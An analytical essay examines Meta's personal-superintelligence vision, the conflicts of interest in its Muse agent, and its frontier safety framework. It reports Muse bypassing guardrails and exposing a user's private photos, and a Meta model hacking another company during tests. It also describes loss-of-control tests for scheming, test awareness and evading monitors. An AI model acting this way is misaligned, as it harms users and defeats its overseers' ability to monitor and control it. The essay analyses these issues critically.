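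The 100-fold figure is only his illustration of what is theoretically possible. With a twofold gain, a system with 10 per cent of compute would have just 18 per cent of the intelligence, and the condition would be easy to meet. Shares of intelligence are also a crude measure of power. People have the advantage of controlling the power stations and being able to pass laws. But one system can put all its intelligence into a single aim, while billions of personal agents would spend much of theirs on tasks such as recipes and homework. Even with two thirds of the total intelligence, those agents might not hold back a system with the remaining third.

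The fallback is to watch for harmful behaviour and adjust, which works only if labs recognise the behaviour in time and can still act. Hendrycks and colleagues call losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-throttle process of this kind, even with the best safeguards available in 2025. They argue that labs can't rehearse its later stages without risking disaster, so the usual method of testing and fixing doesn't work well. Zuckerberg proposes something more limited, but the competition he describes would push labs to keep speeding up. He also considers several labs developing self-improving systems at about the same time. These systems might check one another if some or all were benevolent, but he admits there may be no way to expect that they would be.

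Adoption by billions of users, his test of whether personal agents are aligned, also gives no evidence about a system that works inside a lab on its own goals. If labs did share that system's discoveries fast enough to preserve the balance, the agents that people relied on to check the system would run on methods it had invented. Somebody would have to inspect those methods first, and each month of inspection would increase the system's lead.

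## Whose interests would a Meta agent serve when they conflict?

Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on each agent taking its user's side. He promises this in the August 2026 letter, which defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". That promise is harder to keep when a user's goal would cost Meta money, hurt somebody else or harm the user.

Meta's promise can now be judged against Muse, the agent it released on 8 September 2026. People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

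### Who pays for the agent?

Advertisers provide most of Meta's revenue. PPC Land reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. It spent $31.08 billion on capital projects that quarter and had $784 million of free cash flow left. Zuckerberg does not mention advertising, Facebook or Instagram in the letter. PPC Land asked whose goals take priority when an agent working for a shopper meets an advertising system working for Meta and its advertisers, and found no answer in the letter.

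*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta expects most use of Muse to be free and hopes to profit from a small fee on transactions, though heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month. The merchant would pay the fee, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, and Muse carries no advertisements. etailment's *Meta Muse wickelt 51 Prozent der Agenten-Bestellungen ab* (2026) relays a CNBC report that people expect Meta to introduce advertisements in the long run, perhaps first in Muse's feed, though Meta is under no financial pressure to hurry.

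Muse already helps Meta's advertisers without showing any advertisements. In November 2026 Instagram began prompting people to let Muse organise the posts they save, according to Engadget's *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram*. Many saved posts are advertisements or show products for sale. Kasanmascheff's *Meta Wants to Make More Money From Ads Instagram Users Have Already* gives the example of a shopper who saves an advertisement for shoes and asks Muse to find a deal. If Muse takes her back to the original offer, the retailer gets a second chance to sell to her. A Meta executive told CNBC that this makes advertisements more effective, but the size of the effect is unknown.

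The shopper may be happy, since she wanted the shoes. But she asked for a deal, so a loyal agent would also check shops that had never advertised to her. The advertiser gains most if Muse stops looking once it returns to the advertisement.

### What Meta does with conversations

Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that from 16 December, in most regions, it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose the advertisements and posts they see. Someone who chatted about hiking might see posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not select advertisements using conversations on topics such as religion, health, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership. This list may not be complete, but it does not include debt, divorce or job loss. The exclusion also mentions only advertisements, not recommended posts.

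Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot opt out of this use of their chats. Later that month, in EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate and suspend the practice.

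Muse has different rules. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and Meta says it does not share the conversations or the data on that machine with its advertising systems. Meta does train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they turn this off.

| Where someone talks to Meta's AI | Can Meta read it? | Does Meta use it to choose advertisements? |
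|---|---|---|
| Meta AI on Facebook or Instagram | Yes | Yes, in most regions, apart from the excluded topics |
| Meta AI on WhatsApp, ordinary chat | Yes | On Meta's other apps, only if the user has linked the accounts |
| Incognito Chat with Meta AI | Meta says no | No, if Meta cannot read it |
| Muse | Yes, until the encrypted version arrives | Meta says no |

The last row may change. On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta would eventually let people choose to connect Muse to its other apps to personalise the content and advertisements there, according to Kasanmascheff. A free choice would be consistent with "their goals, not ours", but whether it is free would depend largely on whether the connection is off by default, because Meta already has training on by default.

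### Has the private mode arrived?

Three months before Zuckerberg promised a fully private mode for agents, Meta launched a similar mode for its chatbot, Incognito Chat, on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) explains that it processes messages in a secure environment that Meta says it cannot see into, and that conversations disappear by default. It handles only text, according to Jungco's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (2026). Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* reported that Meta also promised Side Chat, which would give private help with a conversation the user is having with someone else.

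Incognito Chat covers questions to a chatbot, but not the kind of agent the letter describes, which reads its user's email and remembers her plans. Meta promised a version of Muse "later this year" that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. On 25 September, Fried still described that version as coming soon.

Until then, users depend on Meta's other protections. A separate program called the Sentinel has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet, and Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. But in the week of the launch, Meta employees testing Muse reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. In one case, an agent asked to identify the toys in photographs of a child's birthday party bypassed its guardrails and exposed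 the user's private photos. Meta had already delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure.

Encryption would not stop an agent from favouring Meta. Muse could run on a machine that only its user can unlock, send out no private data, and still prefer hotels that pay Meta, because the preference would be in the model or its instructions, which Meta writes.

### Booking a hotel

Suppose a woman asks Muse to book a quiet hotel for the weekend. The River Hotel costs $400 and would be worth $500 to her, a gain of $100. The Station Hotel costs $440 and would be worth $480 to her, a gain of $40. Every hotel pays Meta 2 per cent of the price. The Station Hotel has also bought placement and pays Meta another $30 for each guest Muse sends.

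Digiday imagines an honest way to sell such placement. Muse would give its own recommendation, then list a few alternatives marked "sponsored". A hotel could pay to be listed as an alternative but not to be recommended. Suppose one user in ten then picks the Station Hotel, and a user who sees only one hotel always books it.

| What Muse shows | Average gain to the user | Average income to Meta |
|---|---|---|
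| River Hotel only | $100 | $8.00 |
| River Hotel recommended, Station Hotel marked as sponsored | $94 | $11.08 |
| Station Hotel recommended, payment not disclosed | $40 | $38.80 |

The figures are invented, but the order of the rows would be the same for any hotel that pays for placement and suits the user less well. Zuckerberg's definition rules out the last row. It probably allows the middle one, since the user can see who paid and some people would prefer the other hotel. But the labeled placement leaves the average user slightly worse off and earns Meta a little, and Meta would decide how prominent to make the label.

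Now suppose there is no placement payment, as is the case with Muse at present. Meta earns $8 from one hotel and $8.80 from the other, so it has little reason to favour either. But suppose there is also a guesthouse that costs $300, would be worth $450 to her, and takes bookings only by telephone. It is the best choice by $50, but Meta earns nothing from it. A transaction fee therefore still gives Meta a reason to favour merchants who pay over those who don't, even though it has little reason to favour one paying merchant over another. The fee also gives Meta a reason to prefer that she travels, because it earns nothing if she stays at home.

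A leaked set of instructions suggests how such a preference could arise without anyone lying to the user. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes a file, first reported by State of Brand, under which Muse checks at most three web stores per request and must fill its top picks with well-known merchants. People can pay inside the chat only for items in Meta's own catalogue. There could be innocent reasons for these rules, since a short search is quick and a famous shop is less likely to be a fraud, but a small shop with a better price may be left out of the comparison.

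Muse asks for approval before it buys anything and keeps a full record of its actions, so the woman can stop a booking she doesn't want. But the record can't show her what she would have been offered if Muse had looked further. Outsiders could test whether payments to Meta affect the recommendations by sending Muse the same requests many times and varying only whether a merchant pays, without reading anybody's conversations.

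Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told CNBC that the company is also considering a charge when Muse saves its user money, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. This would bring Meta's income closer to the user's interests, because Meta would earn more by finding her a cheaper hotel. But somebody has to decide what she would have paid otherwise, and Meta would earn more if that figure were higher.

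McCormick was announcing Muse for Small Business, which can manage a firm's stock and talk to its customers. About 200 million small-business owners already use Meta's apps. If the guesthouse owner signs up, the woman's agent and the owner's agent could settle the price. Both agents would run on Meta's system, and Meta could collect a fee if they agreed. Human agents who act for both sides of a sale raise the same worry, because they get paid only if the sale goes through.

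### Would users notice and leave?

Zuckerberg's answer is that people won't adopt agents that act against them. Meta's recent behaviour gives this argument some support. Less than a year after announcing that it would use chatbot conversations for advertising, Meta released an agent and promised to keep that agent's conversations out of its advertising systems. Fried reads the change as an admission that whoever wins the market for assistants will have to reassure people about their emails, finances and health data. Fear of losing users seems to have changed Meta's policy in this case.

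Users who are unhappy with Muse can also switch to another agent. According to etailment, Muse placed 51 per cent of the AI-agent orders counted by the fraud-prevention company Forter in the week to 22 November, compared with 24 per cent for Grok and 22 per cent for ChatGPT. But although people read about privacy in the news, nobody tells them that a better guesthouse was available. Switching also gets harder as an agent learns more about its user. Muse remembers her friends' dietary restrictions and can hold her logins, all of which she would have to set up again elsewhere.

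Advertisers will push in the other direction. Farhad Divecha, who runs an advertising agency, told Digiday that his clients have many chances to reach customers on Google and Facebook but may have only one with an agent, so paying to be the brand it picks would be "critical". Digiday argues that once a company could buy the recommendation, users would have no reason to trust anything Muse told them. That is a good reason for Meta not to sell recommendations, but a weaker reason not to do smaller things, such as having Muse search fewer shops.

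Meta's defenders can also argue that outsiders can check encryption. PPC Land agrees that experts could examine the private mode technically, but says the promise to serve "their goals, not ours" can't be checked because Meta attaches no measure to it. The hotel test would be one such measure.

Other companies have commercial interests too, and this reply is stronger than it first looks. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September, and on 25 November Muse still couldn't shop there for its users. According to Kasanmascheff, Amazon was concerned in talks about restoring access that outside assistants could take customers past its advertisements and shape the results they see. So a large retailer thinks an agent like Muse might serve shoppers at the expense of its advertising, which counts in Meta's favour. People who choose an assistant from Amazon, Meta or OpenAI are relying on a business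 that wants to influence what they buy.

Austin objects that the public should not trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer people. He also dislikes the idea of charging people a monthly fee to avoid advertisements. His warning applies to an agent with paid placement, which Muse doesn't have yet. The merchant fee creates a milder version of the same problem, and users can't see how it affects any one recommendation.

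### The user and other people

Under the definition, the agent is loyal to its user, and only the "legal and safety boundaries" protect other people. Austin asked about users who value harassment, and he also worries about users who want a superintelligence to plan the oppression of a whole community. He notes that Meta's Community Standards, which govern posts on its platforms, still limit bullying and harassment, although Meta has weakened its rules on hate speech. The models that Meta lets people download do not have to meet even those standards. He also criticises Meta's willingness to please users who want to say that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to write that argument on request.

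Meta can train Muse to refuse to write threats, and the refusal would still work on an encrypted machine. But harassment often consists of acts that look harmless one at a time. A man might ask his agent to find his former partner's new gym, tell him when she posts a photograph, and book the exercise class she attends. On a public platform she could report him, and Meta could look at his account. A fully private mode best protects users from Meta, but it also makes other people harder to protect from them, because Meta couldn't see the pattern and she wouldn't know that an agent was involved. Jungco raised the question of scrutiny when Incognito Chat launched.

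The Sentinel already checks everything Muse sends to the internet. Meta presents it as a protection for the user, and it prompts the user for permission when needed. It could also check for harm to the person at the other end, but Meta would then have to decide what counts as harm, and some users would complain that the company was imposing its values.

Ordinary bargaining raises the problem too. Meta says Muse can get a user more money for a car. If the gearbox slips and a buyer asks about it, the seller still wants the higher price. Lying to the buyer might be illegal, so the legal boundary may rule it out. But steering the conversation towards the new tyres is usually legal, and an agent could be very good at it.

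Brandtzaeg objects to starting from the individual at all. He writes that "the future is also collective", and that people depend on schools, hospitals, trustworthy information and democratic procedures that no private assistant can supply. Climate change and pandemics need collective decisions. If everyone has an agent advancing their interests, people could also become better equipped to compete and less dependent on one another.

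His argument is strongest where loyal agents make everyone worse off. Suppose a clinic releases 100 appointments each morning for 100 patients. If every agent does what its user wants and books two, in case the user's plans change, only 50 patients get an appointment. All the patients would accept a limit of one each, but a single agent that books only one puts its own user at a disadvantage. The clinic has to set the limit, and its authority to do so doesn't come from the patients' agents.

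Zuckerberg could reply that people's goals include their neighbours' welfare, and that agents would make it easier to organise. Neighbours who want a safer crossing could have their agents find a time to meet, draft the letter and collect signatures. That is a real benefit, and Brandtzaeg also asks how AI could help people live together. But it depends on the neighbours wanting to organise, and he thinks agents may weaken that wish.

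Brandtzaeg calls this "AI individualism", in which people get advice and support from a chatbot instead of from acquaintances and neighbours, and lose the habit of giving support in return. A personal agent may seem to care for its user without ever needing care itself. Brandtzaeg accepts that it could be a lifeline for isolated people. His evidence of harm is mostly that heavier chatbot use goes with greater loneliness, which could also mean that lonely people use chatbots more. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found only small effects on users' social lives, but a trial that short can hardly test Brandtzaeg's prediction, which concerns whole societies over many years.

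### The user and the user's own good

Zuckerberg's principle that people should decide what matters in their own lives is hardest to apply to children. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted its chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. Its spokesman admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

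Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to have romantic conversations with them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In January 2026 Meta said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a new version was ready.

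A teenager who asks a chatbot to play a boyfriend is pursuing a goal. Meta had allowed its chatbots to go along with such requests, and the remedy was a central rule that overrode what the user wanted. The harm in this case came from too few central values, although Zuckerberg complains that labs impose such values on users.

According to Brandtzaeg, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived users about the safety of its platforms and enabled child sexual exploitation on them, which led to a $375 million penalty. Days before Zuckerberg published the letter, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. Together, the two sums equal about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue. Brandtzaeg concludes that giving people access to a company's technology is no substitute for public oversight of the company. The case concerned social media, but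 Meta would also set the boundaries for its AI agents.

Meta restricts Muse to people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). This avoids the problem for now, but Zuckerberg's vision includes children. In the letter he describes his eight-year-old daughter writing code and making videos with AI, and promises every student a tutor with unlimited patience.

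Adults also have conflicting goals, and Meta's income from Muse can depend on which one they pursue. Shopping is Muse's most common use. One user in four buys through it, and the average purchase is more than $200, according to figures from Zuckerberg reported by etailment. Suppose a man asks Muse to help him pay off his credit card by the summer, and a month later tells it to buy a $200 coat. Muse could remind him about the card when it asks him to approve the purchase, and then do as he says. That would serve both of his goals and leave the decision to him. At a fee of 2 per cent, Meta would lose $4 each time someone like him decided not to buy.

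## What has Meta bound itself to do?

Zuckerberg's letters describe what he wants AI to do for people. Meta's rules for building and releasing its strongest models are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026. The framework opens with the same vision of personal superintelligence for everyone, but its rules cover only catastrophes.

An outcome counts only if it meets four conditions. Testers must be able to trace and simulate a plausible route to it. Its effects must be devastating and large-scale. It must be impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI. The harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. An agent that steers shoppers towards merchants who pay Meta would not qualify, and neither would one that slowly makes its user dependent. Meta writes that it handles gradual or partly repairable harms through other processes.

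Meta wrote the framework and can rewrite it, but the framework has legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves the choice of thresholds largely to developers, so how much it constrains them depends on what they promise.

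### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta published the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, in line with the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed in May 2024. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. The April 2026 version kept the levels and added loss of control as a third area, but changed what Meta would do at each level.

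| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

Meta also changed the main test for placing a model in the upper levels. The test used to be whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning be an essential factor in it. Now it is usually enough that the model could "substantially contribute", meaning be a material factor. Suppose a model would cut the time a small group needs to make a nerve agent from two years to six months, though a few such groups might have managed without it. Meta could argue under the old wording that the model enabled nothing unique, but that argument is much harder to make under the new wording.

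So more models should reach the high and critical levels, and the consequences of reaching them are weaker. At the high level the difference is smaller than it seems from the labels, because Meta must still build and validate safeguards that reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate before deploying it.

The change at the critical level is larger. A model is critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance because thieves might steal its parameters during training. It is also critical if releasing it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and no safeguard could prevent this in the planned release. Meta would then continue development only once it had validated safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate. That could still mean a long pause, but Meta has removed the level at which its rule was simply to stop. In Meta's summary table, the only condition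 for continuing development is that the risk be "within acceptable levels". Meta promises to secure a critical model's parameters only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not attach to high-risk models.

In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of the first version doubted that Meta would ever stop. The post argued that Meta could avoid the rule by planning a narrower release, or by pointing out that very aggressive safeguards would make the model safe, though much less useful. The April version leaves part of this loophole, because one route to the critical level still depends on "the proposed deployment context". The other route is harder to avoid, since a model that is dangerous during training is dangerous whatever release Meta plans.

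The critic also found the listed safeguards, such as fine-tuning and filters against misuse, unpromising from what Meta had said about them. Meta answered with the revision, which its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described as "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair for testing, because the new version contains figures that outsiders can dispute, though some are low. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable model refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time. The threshold drops to 40 per cent when testers use known tricks to get round its refusals.

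A model could therefore give an unsafe answer to six out of ten such attempts and pass. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer 94 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and Meta writes that it may set a stricter threshold for more dangerous models. But a company that promises validated safeguards could reasonably require more than this.

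### What counts as losing control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could do a great deal in the real world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It looks at its own ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it afterwards, both of which would probably have to fail before control was lost. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow.

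Evaluation could fail if AI sped up AI research so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them. It could also fail if a model recognised tests and behaved differently during them, which worries Bengio. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled the monitor or learned to look obedient while doing something else.

Meta starts with fairly simple tests of whether a model can do three things:

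- complete software tasks, alone and consistently, that would take a professional two hours or more
- perform differently on important benchmarks when the test is designed to draw this out
- carry out a main task and a conflicting side task together without doing the main one much worse.

In the last test, for example, testers might ask a model to copy out the card numbers from a customer database while still tidying it correctly. A model that fails all three tests receives the lowest risk rating. If it passes any of them, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether it can do the research of a senior Meta engineer or complete a side task without a monitor noticing.

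Some of the harder tests put the burden of proof on Meta. A model counts as able to evade detection if Meta "cannot rule out" the ability with reasonable confidence. This rule is sensible because a model that was very good at hiding would leave no evidence in the results.

Meta tests what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Once a model is capable enough, Meta's examples of acceptable results are at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 per cent on the Agent Misalignment test. If the second score is the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves, an agent could misbehave in half of those runs and still be acceptable. Meta calls these thresholds illustrative and expects to revise them.

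The framework fits awkwardly with the August letter, in which Zuckerberg would let a self-improving AI direct its own goals and substantial compute. In the framework, Meta lists an AI acquiring computing resources for its own objectives as a possible way to lose containment. The two could be consistent if Meta assigned the compute and could always take it back, but Meta has not explained how it would ensure this.

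### What the Muse reports found

Meta promises a preparedness report, an account of its risk tests and safeguards, for each new frontier model it releases. The first, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, accompanied the model in April 2026. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas, including loss of control, when the model runs inside its Meta AI assistant. The tests covered scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate), awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend).

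Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios that University of Maryland researchers developed with Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. An outside benchmark is better than one Meta made itself, but this one is only partly independent, since Meta had bought a stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

A later version of Muse Spark has several agents work on one problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave this version the same risk ratings as the original.

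By July, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model's ratings before safeguards had risen to high risk in some areas, though its loss-of-control rating stayed at "moderate or lower". Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and released the model. The release followed Meta's revised rule, since a high rating under the old labels meant "Do not release".

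A rating of "moderate or lower" for loss of control does not distinguish a model that failed the simple tests from one that passed them but did not do well enough on the harder ones, though the second is much closer to being dangerous. The second case is more likely for Meta's strongest models, since Meta advertises them for long software projects. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced two of these models on 12 October, praised their ability to keep working on a hard goal by "trying alternative approaches, working through blockers". This is useful when the blocker is a missing file but dangerous when it is a guardrail. Meta writes that Muse Wonder also asks for clarification when needed and checks in before important actions, so the most important tests are those that show whether it does so under pressure.

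Meta began selling Muse Wonder before its full safety report was ready. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta published a shorter summary, called a model card, and promised the full report later. In the card, Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the risk with them as moderate or lower. The framework requires a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows Meta to publish it after release. But customers and researchers had to trust Meta's rating when they started using the model.

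Meta has been more careful at least once. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without its strongest reasoning mode, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said would follow once Meta completed additional safety testing.

### The missing specification

None of these tests measures whether an agent serves its user's goals rather than Meta's. The natural place to define that is a model specification, a public document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published one. In April 2026 Meta promised to publish one for each of its frontier models, along with the results of testing how well the models followed it. It set no date, and by December 2026 there was no sign of a published specification, without which the promised tests cannot start.

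The topics Meta says it will cover include honesty, following instructions, refusing requests, "adherence to standards of reasonable care", accepting shutdown, and not seeking power by coercion. Most users would want all of these, but they are also values that a company chooses for everyone. In his letter, Zuckerberg criticizes other labs for doing this.

Two of the topics could settle questions that his definition of alignment leaves open. Reasonable care, which in law usually means taking care not to harm others, could give some protection to people other than the user. Honesty could affect the man who wants his agent to invent a job interview for his girlfriend. The agent could write the lie for him if Meta requires only that the model itself be honest with its user, but not if Meta requires honesty towards everyone the agent deals with.

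The list doesn't cover conflicts between the user and Meta. To carry out "their goals, not ours", the specification would need a rule such as one requiring the agent to ignore whether a hotel pays Meta when a user asks for the best hotel. The hotel test would then show whether Meta followed the rule. Without such a rule, Meta could publish the specification and pass all its own tests without making the letter's central promise any more binding.

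The nearest substitute is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long article published the day Meta launched its Muse agent. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explains how the product works so that readers can judge "how much" to trust it. The article describes one product's protections and makes no commitment about how Meta's future models will behave.

### A board that its founder controls

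Under the framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The director works under the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also leads model development. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate against those who do so in good faith.

Zuckerberg went further in the August letter, writing that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. He wrote that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, and that the board would also review whether each release met the criteria. He encouraged other labs to do the same. He did not write that the board could block a release that failed the review, and Meta has not published the criteria. Version 2 of the framework, the latest public version, gives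 the board only general oversight of Meta's compliance.

The letter acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined when they elect directors, so a board that rejected too many releases might lose its seats.

Two months later, a company filing showed how far the board could resist Zuckerberg. Meta wanted a new class of shares to help pay for its AI spending, and Zuckerberg wanted to be able to sell stock without losing control. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*, the directors thought this unfair to other shareholders, and by early September the talks had nearly broken down. The three directors negotiating with him discussed what they could do if he refused to compromise, including resigning.

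The directors won some concessions. Zuckerberg agreed to stay a resident of California for eight years, with exceptions, and accepted limits on how many shares he could sell while keeping his votes. But he kept control of the company and had enough votes to approve the new shares himself. The directors evidently have some influence, because their resignation would embarrass the company and alarm investors. But they might have days to use that influence over a model release, compared with months in the share negotiations, and they would depend on Meta's staff to explain the risks.

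### Models for the government and for everyone

Zuckerberg wants labs to share with the government their intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. He worded this as something all frontier labs should do, not as a promise by Meta.

The proposal came after a dispute over government testing. In June 2026, according to a New York Times story relayed by Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*, officials had emailed Meta asking it to submit its models voluntarily for federal review. Unnamed sources told the Times that Meta was the only large American developer without such an agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had signed one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

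The Trump administration was also preparing a voluntary 30-day review of new models. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* reported that Zuckerberg opposed it because 30 days was a significant time in such a fast-moving field. Sharing checkpoints would avoid the delay and could give officials more time to prepare than a review at the end. But developers often train refusals into a model late, so officials would learn little from a mid-training checkpoint about how the released version behaves. They would need time with the finished model to assess that.

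Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model, on the same day its letter promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". In October it released Muse Spark Open, which users can run on a powerful desktop computer, according to Business Today's *Meta launches Muse Spark Open model to run on Mac Studio*. Of everything Meta has released, Muse Spark Open comes closest to AI that a person controls, because users can run it without sending Meta anything and can retrain it to suit their own goals.

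They can also retrain it to stop refusing. For open releases, the framework requires Meta to assume that an attacker will continue training the model. If an open model were as capable as Muse Spark 1.1 in an area where that model reached the high level, Meta's definition would make it a frontier model, with its own preparedness report. Training it to refuse would be a weak safeguard because anyone could undo that training, so Meta would have to make the model less capable in the dangerous area or keep its parameters private. A small, weaker model would avoid the problem, which may be one reason the letter promises only "some" open models.

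### Delays, incidents and outside checks

Zuckerberg's favourite evidence that Meta takes safety seriously is its delay of Muse. In September 2026 he wrote on X that Meta had postponed Muse for several months to carry out more safety and security checks, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Meta postponed the Muse agent but not the models behind it, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*.

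Zuckerberg told the story to argue against a coordinated slowdown, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a few days before. He wrote that Meta had not asked everyone else to delay first. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) summed up his position as leaving it to each company to make its own technology safe. He added that a lab whose AI caused harm would face serious legal and financial consequences.

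The delay shows that Meta will give up some months of a product's sales for security. It is weaker evidence of how Meta would act in a race between labs, because a company can delay a shopping agent while it keeps training stronger models. The extra months also did not prevent the failures that employees reported in launch week. The legal penalties in New Mexico over child safety were tiny compared with Meta's advertising revenue.

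In the same post, Zuckerberg also wrote that the "significant majority" of Meta's compute went to serving users rather than improving its own AI systems, and suggested that other labs could offer similar guarantees. The claim about Meta's compute would be easy to check if Meta published the figures, but it has not given a percentage or explained how it counts the compute that trains the next model, which serves both purposes.

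A more serious test came in August 2026, with the disclosure that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express counted Meta among four developers whose models had taken unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. Under the framework, Meta must promptly update a model's preparedness report if a major incident materially changes its assessment of the risk. But such an escape doesn't fit either of the loss-of-control outcomes that Meta rates, because the model could have got out even if staff were able to evaluate and monitor it. Meta lists "loss of ability to contain AI" among the scenarios it can't rate without more research. A model could therefore break into another company's systems and keep a loss-of-control rating of "moderate or lower", although the cybersecurity tests might detect the same ability.

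Independent experts gave Meta a D in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The experts grade developers on six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Meta revised its framework and published its first Muse report four months later, so the grade reflects neither.

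These experts can judge only what a company makes public. An auditor with access to the models and internal records could learn much more, and Meta has agreed in principle to have one. On 29 September 2026 Zuckerberg and the heads of other large technology companies met President Trump and accepted a voluntary accord on internal controls. According to Zuckerberg's account to Fox News, reported in B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), each company assesses its own risks, outsiders audit the work, and the company's board reviews the auditors' reports.

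This goes beyond the framework, under which Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate". Zuckerberg called it a beginning the whole industry could support. In the remarks B.T. quotes, he said only that the boards would see the auditors' reports, and did not promise to make them public.
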